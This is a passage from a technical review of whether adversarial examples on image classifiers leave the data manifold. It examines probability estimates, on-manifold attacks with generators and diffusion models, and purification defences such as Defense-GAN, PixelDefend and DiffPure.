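A bigger problem for applying these results to attacks is that noise spreads evenly over all directions, while an attack uses only one. If 27% of the directions around a photograph lead to other probable images, an attack could lie entirely within those directions or entirely outside them. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to noise that is stronger in some pixels or spatial frequencies than in others. Measurements made with such noise could reflect attacks more closely, but the extension was developed for restoring damaged images.

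Researchers draw different conclusions from the success of diffusion models. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) cites growing support for the theory that these models do especially well on data concentrated near a low-dimensional manifold. Guth and colleagues think the dimensions they estimated are too high to explain how networks learn from so few photographs, and suspect that images have some further regularity that nobody has described. One candidate is the near-independence of distant image regions.

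### Are the classes connected?

Guth and colleagues also found that lowering a photograph's contrast makes it more probable, while changing its brightness makes little difference. Any photograph can therefore be turned into any other, by fading the first to plain grey and then fading in the second, without passing through very improbable images. This seems to contradict Brown and colleagues' proposal that natural images form separate pieces.

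The two claims conflict less than they appear to. The network gives every image a positive density by design, so the support of its distribution is connected regardless of the data. Nearly plain images have high density but fill so little volume that few appear in a dataset. A plain grey image no longer shows a cat or a dog, so the classes could still be separate if membership requires a recognizable object.

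Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, tested straight paths instead, by blending pairs of images from different classes pixel by pixel. They rejected any image whose probability under their generative model was below a threshold. On MNIST, every blend passed for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs, as we would expect if the classes were separate. On CIFAR-10, every blend passed for all 1,179 pairs, although the threshold rejected 21% of real test photographs. The blends were slightly more probable on average than the photographs.

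When Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, blends of the resulting images behaved like blends of CIFAR-10 images. The digits were as easy to classify as before, but most of the probability now depended on the background. A dip in probability between classes is therefore visible only when class accounts for much of the variation between images.

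Guth and colleagues got a different result from their own blends. According to their appendix, blending made most photographs much less probable and only the densely textured ones slightly more probable, although they write in the main text that blending typically raises probability.

Kindermans and Staats have another objection to assuming that classes are separate. If the data contain no images on the true boundary between classes, researchers cannot measure how close an image is to being ambiguous, so they cannot distinguish an obvious mistake from an understandable one.

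### Could low probability replace "off the manifold"?

If there is no edge, the off-manifold explanation could become the claim that attacks move images to regions of low probability. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) tested this with PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the preceding ones and multiplies the predicted probabilities to get the probability of the whole image. The model was trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Probability was measured in bits per dimension, the number of bits needed to describe each pixel value, so higher values mean less probable images. Test photographs averaged 3.0. Four kinds of attack with a budget of 8/255 all made the images systematically less probable, although PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier.

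However, random noise of up to 8 levels also made the images less probable. Only 175 of 10,000 clean test images needed more than 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 9,874 of the noisy ones. This was almost inevitable, because describing a random choice among the 17 whole numbers from −8 to 8 alone takes about 4.1 bits. Low probability isn't enough to cause errors, since the classifier was still right on 87% of the noisy images, while an iterative attack with the same budget reduced its accuracy to 0%.

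Song and colleagues respond that the training data did not guarantee this resistance to noise. They describe a modified classifier that gives a random label to any image above 4.5 bits per dimension. It would be right on about 90.6% of clean test images but only 11.0% of noisy ones. The example is a fair argument that a classifier can do well on test images and still make errors in improbable regions, but it doesn't explain why real networks resist noise and fail under attack. They also built a defence that moves images towards higher probability, but a later attack largely defeated it, according to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

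A model can also misclassify images to which it assigns high probability. Fetaya and colleagues used their generative model to classify images and reject improbable ones, then adapted an attack to avoid rejection. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded every time with an L2 budget of about 0.13, roughly a quarter of the usual one. On MNIST it never succeeded, probably because the altered image had to cross the improbable region between classes.

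They also prove that even a nearly perfect model cannot guarantee detection. In their example, almost all of one class lies in a thin shell around a ball, and the rest lies inside the ball. A model that spreads this class evenly over the shell and ball is almost exactly right, because in many dimensions the shell has nearly all the volume. But the model gives the class too low a density inside the ball and assigns points there to another class. Moving a point slightly inwards from the shell then changes its predicted label while making the point more probable.

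Generative models are also unreliable at recognizing unfamiliar images. Fetaya and colleagues cite earlier work in which models assigned higher probabilities to images from other datasets than to the images they were trained on. Guth and colleagues explain how this can happen even when a model is accurate. The density of a group of images is its frequency divided by its volume, and in high dimensions a small difference in spread changes the volume enormously. If one group spreads 1% less than another in each of 4,096 dimensions, its volume is about 10^18 times smaller. That group could be a billion times rarer and still have a density about a billion times higher.

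For the same reason, the most probable images are often unnatural. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports that diffusion models gave their highest probabilities to blurry or cartoon-like pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. Song and colleagues warn that a defence allowed to make large changes would turn every input into the most probable image. In the noisy-disc example, with 781 directions leaving the surface, a perfectly clean disc is about 10^170 times more probable than a typical noisy photograph of one, but the camera would almost never produce it.

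A test that rejects images for being too probable or too improbable would have to accept a very wide range, because real photographs vary so much in probability. Going from 3.0 to 4.5 bits per dimension lowers the density by about 4.5 decibels per dimension, roughly an eighth of the spread that Guth and colleagues found among test photographs. An attacked picture of a bird in an empty sky could therefore still be more probable than an unaltered picture of gravel.

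## What do attacks confined to a known or learned manifold show?

Some attacks can only produce images that lie on a chosen manifold, and they still fool classifiers, so an adversarial example does not have to leave the manifold. Ordinary attacks leave it almost at right angles, but so does random noise in a space with this many dimensions, and the one study that compared them found the attacks about as perpendicular as noise. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022, and they use different definitions of "on the manifold".

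### What counts as on the manifold

Researchers who generate their own data know the manifold exactly. For photographs, many train a generative model, find the latent code of a photograph, and accept any image that the model produces from a slightly different code. Others instead restrict the direction of the change to a flat approximation of the data, such as the tangent space of a generative model's outputs or the principal components of the training images with the most variance.

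In *OMG-ATTACK*, Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano (2023) define the manifold of a class as all the images that a perfect classifier would assign to that class. Since nobody has a perfect classifier, they train a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish altered images from real ones, and reward the attack for fooling it. This discriminator scores small patches and averages the scores, so it could rate an image as real even if its parts do not belong together.

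These definitions give different results even for simple images of a disc. Suppose the original image is again the soft-edged disc of radius 7, and the task is to say whether the disc is large. A perfect generator uses the disc's position and radius as its latent code, and the latent attack may move the disc by at most two pixels. The tangent attack adds to each pixel the rate at which that pixel changes as the disc starts to move right. The table gives each definition's verdict on three altered images.

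| Altered image | Exact surface | Small latent change | Tangent direction | Perfect judge of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc moved five pixels | on | off | off | on |
| Tangent step of one pixel | off | off | on | on |
| Faint checkerboard added | off | off | off | on |

Because the surface curves, the tangent step of about 1.2 ends about 0.4 from the nearest disc image. For a step of length 0.5, the usual L2 budget, the gap is only about 0.06, so the exact and tangent definitions nearly agree at that scale.

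Some recent attacks mix definitions of the manifold. A generator with k latent numbers can reach a set of at most k dimensions. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) raises this limit to 2k by adding the difference between two generator outputs to the original image. The paper argues that such changes keep their meaning because both outputs lie on the generator's manifold. This argument fails for images of discs, because subtracting a disc on the right from a disc on the left leaves a bright patch and a dark patch, and adding these to a central disc does not give a disc.

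### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues used points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, so they needed no generative model. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The attack moves a point in steps to increase the classifier's loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. After each step, it rescales the point to its original distance from the centre, so the point stays on its sphere and keeps its correct label.

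A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from starting points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that errors on a high-dimensional sphere must be close to most points unless the errors are extremely rare, as with the noisy drawings in the previous section. For a given error rate, the errors are furthest from typical points if they form a cap around one pole. But each coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045, so nearly all points are close to the equator. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, a distance of about 0.10. Even for an error rate of one in ten million,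 the distance is only about 0.23.

Enough training data can remove the errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, which computes a weighted sum of 500 squared coordinates and makes no errors if every weight is between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all the weights were in that range and no adversarial examples existed. A version trained on one million points had more than 300 weights outside the range. Its estimated error rate was still at most one in 100 billion, so random testing would almost never have found an error.

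Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so only one direction leaves it, whereas thousands would leave the supposed image manifold. The theorem also doesn't carry over to real images in any simple way. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of hypothetical errors that covers 1% of the digits but is 6.59 away from a digit on average. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the geometry of handwritten digits would allow much more robustness than that network had.

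### Letters with known transformations

Stutz and colleagues built a data set called FONTS, whose manifold is known. They drew the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces at 28 by 28 pixels, with random shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image, so the manifold has at most six dimensions in a space of 784.

The on-manifold attack changes these six numbers to increase the classifier's loss, producing the same letter, slightly tilted or stretched, which the classifier mislabels. The ordinary attack may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and its changes look like noise. Stutz and colleagues searched for the point on the manifold closest to each image from the ordinary attack, and it was almost always the original letter. They concluded that ordinary attacks leave the manifold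 in an almost perpendicular direction.

An attack along a surface can also go too far and turn a 5 into a genuine 6, in which case the classifier is right to change its answer. Stutz and colleagues exclude such cases by definition. If an image has label y, an altered version x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example only if

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

where f is the classifier and p is the true distribution of images and labels. In words, the classifier must give a wrong answer while the original label is still the most likely one. They illustrate this with two classes that each consist of a single number, 0 and ε. Changing 0 to ε alters the predicted label, but it also alters the true one, so it is not an adversarial example. They use the same reasoning to dispute a well-known toy example in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust, because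 the attack in that example changes the true label.

The definition applies only where the data distribution assigns some probability. Outside the distribution's support, p(y | x̃) is undefined, so the definition does not determine the correct label for a disc with a checkerboard on it. For ordinary attacks, researchers rely on the small perturbation budget to keep the label unchanged.

### Learned manifolds, one per class

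For real images, Stutz and colleagues replaced the known surface with VAE-GANs, which combine a variational autoencoder with the discriminator of a GAN. They trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, so that every output should belong to that class, and used latent codes of ten numbers. The attack could change each latent number by up to 0.3. It worked on all three data sets, which were EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and the changes were often meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. On CelebA, most of the altered faces looked unrealistic, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to the generators.

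Stutz and colleagues needed a separate generator for each class. With a single generator for all classes, some attacks crossed into another class even with the latent budget reduced to 0.1. Training on the resulting images slightly reduced test accuracy because some had the wrong label.

Their main experiment varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, with five networks for each size. As the training set grew, test error fell, and so did the success rate of on-manifold attacks. The link between the two was strong on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, and for one simple type of network it remained near 100% whatever the test error. Only networks trained on attacked images became more resistant to ordinary attacks with more data.

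The link with test error supports Stutz and colleagues' view that on-manifold errors are ordinary generalization errors. More data eventually removed the errors on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres too, but even a network that made no errors in 20 million tests there was still easy to attack. The difference is probably due to dimension. A small set of errors can be far from most points on a six-dimensional surface, but not on a 499-dimensional one. Gilmer and colleagues' attack stopped finding errors when they reduced the spheres to fewer than 100 dimensions. If the manifold of photographs has around 26 dimensions, a low test error would protect most photographs from on-manifold attacks, but if it has thousands, it might not.

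Training on on-manifold adversarial examples improved test accuracy, especially when there were few training images. Random changes to the latent code did not help, so the benefit came from searching for difficult images. The improvement was largest on FONTS, where the manifold is known exactly, and almost disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. It returned on Fashion-MNIST when Stutz and colleagues replaced the generator with adversarially chosen shifts, rotations and similar transformations.

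### Is a right angle surprising?

Attacks leave the manifold almost perpendicularly, but this does not by itself show that classifiers are especially weak in those directions, because a random direction is also almost perpendicular to the manifold. As with the discs in the first section, a random direction has on average only d/D of its squared length along the surface, or roughly √(d/D) of its length. For CIFAR-10, with D = 3,072 and an estimate of d = 26, this is √(26/3,072), or about 9%, which corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees to the surface.

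The distances that Stutz and colleagues measured cannot distinguish an attack from random noise. The FONTS manifold has six dimensions in a 784-dimensional image space, so noise would end up at a distance from it of about 99.6% of the noise's own length. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold by the flat space through each test image and its 50 nearest neighbours, and noise would end up about 97% of its length away from that space. They found that attacks also ended up at a distance from the manifold practically equal to the size of the change.

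They also give a theoretical reason to expect a right angle between the loss gradient and the manifold. If the loss is constant along the manifold near an image, no small step along the manifold increases it, so the gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. This assumption is plausible because a well-trained network has a loss close to zero on most natural images. But a loss close to zero can still have a slope, and the gradient's direction depends on the relative sizes of the slopes along and away from the manifold, however small they are. The on-manifold attacks also succeed only because the loss rises along the manifold, so it cannot be constant over the whole region they search.

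Shamir and colleagues compared the directions of attacks with random directions. They trained autoencoders on MNIST, two CIFAR-10 classes (planes and cars) and two ImageNet classes (goldfish and great white sharks). To find the tangent space at an image, they changed each latent number slightly and recorded how the decoded image changed. They then split each L2 attack into parts along and perpendicular to this space.

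In the table, "share" means the length of the attack's part along the manifold divided by the length of the whole attack, calculated from the reported average ratios.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of pixel space | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Latent numbers | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Share expected for a random direction | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| Share measured for attacks | 27% | 18% | 18% |

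Only the CIFAR-10 attacks were more perpendicular to the manifold than expected by chance, and only slightly. On MNIST, almost twice as much of the attacks' length lay along the manifold as would for random noise. These figures give little support to Shamir and colleagues' theory that training creates especially steep gradients perpendicular to the image manifold. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST differs because even a linear classifier does well on it.

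They present two further results as evidence for the theory. The part of the attack along the manifold contributed only 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the classifier's output on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When they confined the attack to the tangent space, it had to go 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7 times as far to change the label, while an attack confined to the perpendicular directions needed only 1% to 3% more distance than an unrestricted one.

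Almost all of this follows from the shares in the table. Near an image, a classifier's output is roughly linear, and the best L2 attack follows its gradient. If a share c of the gradient's length is along the manifold, that part contributes c² of the attack's effect, and an attack confined to the manifold must go 1/c times as far for the same effect. The measured shares predict contributions of 7%, 3% and 3%, and distances 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 times as long. These predictions are close to the measured values, so the three experiments largely measure the same quantity, which is close to chance.

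An attack confined to a random flat space with the same number of dimensions would also have to go about five to seven times as far, so the perpendicular directions are useful to an attacker mainly because there are so many of them. This comparison depends on the autoencoder, which reproduces the photographs imperfectly. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder may also have more dimensions than the true manifold.

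The direction of a change still affects what the change looks like. The small part of an attack that lay along the manifold tended to resemble the target class. In one example it opened the loops of an 8 so it looked more like a 2, and in another it turned the ground under a plane blue, like the sea under a ship. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a related pattern on CIFAR-10, where loss was lower on batches of attacked images whose changes had a larger tangential part. The paper uses this pattern to set a separate budget for each training image.

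### ImageNet pictures from a generator

The learned manifolds of Stutz and colleagues only approximate real images. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, avoided this mismatch by changing the data. They trained StyleGAN, a GAN, on photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories. For each photograph, they searched for the latent code whose output looked most similar and replaced the photograph with that output. The resulting data set, On-Manifold ImageNet, has 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images, all exact outputs of the generator.

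They compared pixel attacks, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, with latent attacks that could change each number in the code by up to 0.02. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, made the same comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using generators that take the class label as an input to keep the label fixed. The table gives network accuracy on unaltered images, under pixel attack and under latent attack, in that order.

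| Training images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | On-Manifold ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 98.8 / 3.9 / 10.7% | 91.8 / 5.4 / 3.4% | 74.7 / 0.0 / 0.3% |
| With pixel attacks | 98.7 / 95.5 / 15.5% | 80.7 / 50.2 / 8.5% | 73.3 / 38.9 / 7.2% |
| With latent attacks | 98.6 / 2.1 / 96.8% | 78.9 / 3.2 / 26.7% | 78.1 / 0.3 / 27.5% |
| With both | 98.5 / 95.7 / 96.0% | 79.2 / 49.8 / 28.5% | 78.0 / 37.9 / 20.5% |

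Xiao and colleagues also list results for ImageNet, but these repeat Lin and colleagues' figures almost exactly, so they are not an independent test.

On all three data sets, training against either pixel attacks or latent attacks gave little protection against the other. A network can be fairly robust to small pixel changes and still fail on images that a generator produces from slightly different codes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training against both kinds of attack worked about as well as training against each separately. For On-Manifold ImageNet, it gave somewhat less protection against latent attacks than latent training alone. But Lin and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on that data set by about ten percentage points over pixel training alone under L2 attacks and artificial fog, neither of which they had used in training.

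Latent training had a less consistent effect on accuracy on unaltered images. It raised accuracy on On-Manifold ImageNet from 74.7% to 78.1%, as Stutz and colleagues' results would suggest, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 91.8% to 78.9%. The On-Manifold ImageNet test images come from the same generator as the latent attacks, while the CIFAR-10 test images are real photographs that the generator only approximates.

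Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger than off-manifold ones, but this table can't establish that because the two budgets are in different units. They also chose the latent budget by how good the generated images looked, and a small change in the latent code can change many pixels by a large amount. Even with these budgets, the pixel attack was stronger against an ordinary MNIST network.

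Lin and colleagues' attacks may also change an image's true class, because one generator covers all ten categories. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, the same arrangement let attacks cross class boundaries. Lin and colleagues used a small latent budget, but only people checking the images could confirm that the labels still fit.

### Attacks along the leading eigenvectors

To compare attacks of equal size in pixel space, Xiao and colleagues also tested L2 attacks confined to subsets of the eigenvectors of the CIFAR-10 images in each class. They counted the eigenvectors with the most variance as on-manifold directions and those with the least as off-manifold. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 12% when the attack used only the top 500 directions, to 22% when it used only the bottom 500, and to about 5% when it could use all 3,072.

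An attack restricted to either set of directions can therefore do most of the damage of an unrestricted attack. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that classifiers are fragile only in directions where natural images hardly vary. For adversarially trained networks, the paper reports accuracies of 58.74% under attacks restricted to the bottom 1,000 directions and 66.43% for the top 1,000. That order contradicts the paper's own conclusion and is probably a mistake.

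However, the top 500 eigenvectors span a much larger space than a thin curved surface. Suppose the surface has 26 dimensions and its tangent directions at some photograph all lie within that space. A random direction in the space would have only about 23% of its length along the surface. An attack that counts as on-manifold in this experiment could therefore be mostly off-manifold by Shamir and colleagues' definition. This may be why Xiao and colleagues found on-manifold attacks so effective, while Shamir and colleagues found that such attacks had to go several times as far.

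Xiao and colleagues also explain mathematically why training against pixel attacks gives so little protection along the manifold. They assume Gaussian data and a model whose loss is the negative log-likelihood, which rises fastest in directions where the data vary least. An attack that maximizes this loss concentrates on those directions, and the model adapts by treating the data as more spread out there. In a direction with variance λ, the variance that the model learns is larger than the true one by a factor of

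1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ))

where L is a penalty on the size of the attack, so a larger budget corresponds to a smaller L. The factor is about 2.6 when λ = 1/L but only about 1.02 when λ is a hundred times larger. Adversarial training therefore changes the model greatly in low-variance directions and hardly at all in high-variance ones.

The eigenvalues of attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 images followed the same pattern. But the theory concerns loss, and a high loss does not imply a wrong label. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, any step in that direction makes the loss infinite, but it can change the predicted label only if the averages of the two classes also differ in that direction.

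Geyer, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to align their gradients with a chosen set of principal variations in the data, and the networks became more robust to gradient-based attacks. This suggests that sensitivity to directions in which the data vary little contributes to vulnerability, though an attack that doesn't rely on gradients would be a stricter test.

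### Newer attacks with diffusion models

Since 2025, researchers have used larger generative models for these attacks, mostly to make them stronger rather than to repeat the earlier measurements. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) encodes a photograph with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, changes the code to mislead a classifier, and decodes the result. Stutz and colleagues used the same method with a much more restrictive manifold. The codes in Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, have 16,384 numbers instead of ten, so about 29% of the length of a random pixel change could lie along the surface.

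Other attacks don't start from an original image. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model as it generates a picture, so that the result looks natural but the classifier mislabels it. The paper treats such pictures as equivalent to ordinary test errors. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) searches the latent codes of a GAN with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful candidates. The paper also counts an attack as successful if the classifier's two most likely labels are nearly tied. Stutz and colleagues' definition would exclude such a case unless the top label was wrong. Such an image may also really be ambiguous.

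The label is easier to guarantee when the classifier's task is to detect AI-generated images. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) changes a diffusion model's random starting noise until a detector mistakes the generated image for a real photograph. Every image the model produces is AI-generated, so the correct label cannot change. The detector's mistakes are therefore genuine on-manifold errors, but the manifold is that of the diffusion model's images, not of photographs.

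Several of these papers report that on-manifold attacks transfer better, meaning that attacks built against one network more often fool others. NatADiff was about as successful as the best existing attacks against the network it targeted, and much more successful against other networks. Bar Tal and colleagues also found better transfer with their discriminator. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* attributes the poor transfer of ordinary attacks to their drifting off the manifold, where networks behave differently from one another. This is plausible, because training data constrain the networks only on the manifold.

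But ordinary attacks often transfer too, and Shamir and colleagues call this the main open problem for their off-manifold account. On-manifold attacks also do not always transfer well. When Stutz and colleagues tested attacks built against a different network, success rates on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST fell sharply for both ordinary and on-manifold attacks, in some cases from above 80% to below 10%.

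## How far do results depend on errors in the generative model?

Errors in a generative model can make an on-manifold experiment underestimate or overestimate a classifier's errors on natural images. The experiment misses errors on natural images that the model cannot produce, and it counts errors on any unnatural images that the model does produce. Defences that replace a suspicious image with a similar natural-looking one are a practical test of these models. The best-known of these defences turned out to be much weaker than first reported, but this does not refute the off-manifold explanation, because errors in the generator may be the cause.

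### Four kinds of error

Suppose the training images in the disc example contain only discs with radii from 3 to 5 or from 7 to 9, and a generator learns to draw them from a short latent code.

If the generator makes the edges of discs slightly too soft, no latent code reproduces a real disc exactly, and a latent attack has to start from a blurred copy. The classifier may already mislabel that copy, and counting this as a successful attack makes on-manifold errors look more common than they are. Researchers can avoid this by first checking that the classifier labels the copy correctly. But the attack also never tries a disc with a correct edge, so it misses any errors on such discs and makes on-manifold errors look rarer than they are.

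A generator may also leave out whole kinds of image, such as discs near the edge of the frame. GANs are prone to this fault, called mode collapse. An attack cannot find errors on images the generator never produces, so on-manifold errors again look rarer than they are.

Some codes may produce unnatural images, such as ovals. If the classifier mislabels an oval, the experiment counts it as an on-manifold error and so overestimates how common these errors are. Even very rare faults matter, because an attack searches for the worst case. If one output in a million is an oval, a person who inspects a few thousand random outputs will probably see none, but an attack may still find one.

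The last kind of error is a bridge between classes. Brown and colleagues proved that a continuous generator with a connected set of codes has connected outputs, so such a generator must also produce discs with radii between 5 and 7. An attack could then shrink a disc from radius 7 to 6.1, where the classifier labels it small. The data contain no such discs and do not determine the right label, so counting this as an error overstates how common on-manifold errors are. Stutz and colleagues avoided such bridges by training a separate generator for each class.

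Errors in the generative model can make the claim that ordinary attacks leave the manifold look stronger or weaker than it is. If the model misses some natural images, even harmless changes seem to leave the manifold, and if it generates too wide a range of images, attacks seem to stay on it.

Lin and colleagues built a data set from their generator's own outputs because, they say, the effect of the mismatch between the true and the learned manifold is difficult to quantify. Their finding that training against both pixel and latent attacks improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks also held for natural photographs, which the generator reproduces only approximately.

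### Separate classes and a connected generator

*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) studies how bridges affect a defence that projects each input onto the generator's range, the set of images it can produce. Jang, Jha and Jha assume that each class has its own manifold, that these manifolds do not touch, and that noise moves each data point slightly off its manifold. They then look at the region where the density of the noisy data is above a threshold.

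Their first theorem gives conditions under which this region keeps the classes apart:

- Choose a value λ and a distance ε such that the noise density is at least λ everywhere within ε of the clean point.
- Let ω be the smallest share of the data that lies within ε of any point on the manifolds. Every point on the manifolds then has a density of at least ωλ, so the region with threshold ωλ contains all the manifolds.
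- Let δ be the distance beyond which the noise density is below ωλ. Points further than δ from every manifold are outside the region.
- If the classes are more than 2δ apart, no connected piece of the region contains two classes.

For example, take two half-circles of radius 1 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05. If ε is also 0.05, then λ is about 39, ω is about 0.008 and δ is about 0.16, so the half-circles must be more than 0.33 apart.

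The second theorem concerns a continuous generator whose codes come from a mixture of Gaussians. It states that if the mixture has fewer Gaussians than the data have separate manifolds, the high-density regions of the real and the generated data have different numbers of connected pieces. The generator therefore gives a density above the threshold to some point where the real density is below it, and this point lies on a bridge between classes.

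The proof is incomplete because it assumes that the generator turns high-density codes into high-density outputs. A generator lowers the density wherever it stretches the codes apart. Suppose the codes are single numbers from a standard Gaussian, and the generator stretches those between −0.01 and 0.01 across a gap of width 2 between two classes. These codes hold 0.8% of the probability, so the density in the gap is only 0.004. With a density threshold of 0.01, the generated data form two pieces even though the codes come from one Gaussian. The theorem therefore needs a limit on how much the generator can stretch the codes, although its conclusion is plausible in practice because such steep changes are hard to learn.

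Jang and colleagues tested the idea on points in a plane that form two half-circles, three spirals or two concentric circles. They trained an ordinary generator without class labels, using one fewer Gaussian than there were classes. They also trained a class-aware generator, which learned each class from its own Gaussian. At a threshold of 0.01, the ordinary generator joined classes, while the class-aware one generally kept them apart.

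They then moved points 0.2 away from the curves, at right angles, and used each generator to project them back. The table gives the average distance between the projected and original points.

| | Half-circles | Spirals | Circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary generator | 0.647 | 1.523 | 0.699 |
| Class-aware generator | 0.148 | 0.443 | 0.180 |

Projection with the ordinary generator more than tripled the points' distance from their original positions. On the spirals, even the class-aware generator increased that distance.

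In some failures, the search for the nearest output ended on a bridge, at a point that belongs to neither class, and in others it ended in the wrong class. The search starts from a random code and keeps moving to nearby outputs that are closer to the input. If it starts on the wrong half-circle, it can get stuck at the closest point there. The classifier then labels that point correctly, but the label is wrong for the input. The theorem explains only the failures that end on bridges. The class-aware search started separately in each class, so part of its advantage may come from better starting points.

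The theorem's main assumption may also not hold for photographs. If rare natural images connect the classes, a generator that produces such images is not making an error.

### Defense-GAN and PixelDefend

In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) proposed a defence of this kind. For each input, it searches for the latent code that makes the generator's output closest to the input in L2 distance, then passes that output to the classifier. On MNIST, they reported accuracies between 92% and 99% for four classifiers under three attacks, compared with 2% to 33% without the defence.

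Some of their own results suggest that these tests were too weak. On Fashion-MNIST, attackers with no access to one of the classifiers reduced its accuracy to between 48% and 59%, while attackers who knew everything about the classifier and the defence reduced it only to 88%. Attackers can always ignore what they know, so the best attack with full knowledge must reduce accuracy at least as much as the best attack without it.

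Samangouei and colleagues also found that a longer search raised accuracy on clean images, but beyond a certain point it lowered accuracy under attack because the output began to reproduce some of the adversarial noise. The GAN's range therefore included images with traces of the attack. They also tried to detect attacks by measuring the distance between an image and the GAN's closest output. This worked for large changes, but with small ones it was hard to catch attacks without also rejecting clean images.

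*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that a stronger attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55%. The paper also found misclassified digits that the GAN could produce, on average about 1.5 times as far from the original digits as ordinary adversarial examples. A perfect projection would leave these digits unchanged, and accuracy would be 0%, so part of Defense-GAN's remaining accuracy came from its imperfect search.

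Shamir and colleagues' on-manifold attacks on MNIST had to move images 3.6 times as far as ordinary attacks did. The classifiers and methods differed, but the gap suggests that how much harder attacks become when they must stay on the manifold depends strongly on which generator represents it.

PixelDefend, which moves images towards higher probability under PixelCNN, lost even more of its reported accuracy in later tests. Song and colleagues reported that it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 2% to 32% under their strongest attack with a budget of 8/255. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* cites an original figure of 46% but measured 9%, and *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) measured 10%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust.

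### Purification with diffusion models

Nie, Guo and colleagues note in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) that researchers usually blame the weakness of earlier defences on flaws in their generators, such as mode collapse in GANs. Their method, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise must be strong enough to mask the adversarial change but weak enough to preserve the content. For CIFAR-10, the noise has a standard deviation of roughly 40 brightness levels out of 255, about five times the usual attack budget.

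"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" supports its method with two theorems. By the first, the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as noise is added. But this is true of any two distributions, such as pictures of cats and pictures of dogs, so it does not show that noise removes the attack before it removes the content. The second gives an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. This limit equals the size of the attack when there is no noise and rises as noise is added, so it never guarantees that purification brings the image closer to the original.

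Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean originals, increasing the average L2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. As a group, however, the purified images resembled clean photographs more than the attacked ones did, as measured by FID. The diffusion model seems to replace the attacked photograph with a different natural-looking picture, usually of the same thing, instead of recovering the original.

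Nie and colleagues compared several generators on a task where a classifier detects glasses in photographs of faces.

| Generator used to purify | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| GAN, code found by search | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| GAN, code from an encoder, then search | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| GAN, code from an encoder | 94.0% | 75.0% |
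| Diffusion model | 93.8% | 90.6% |

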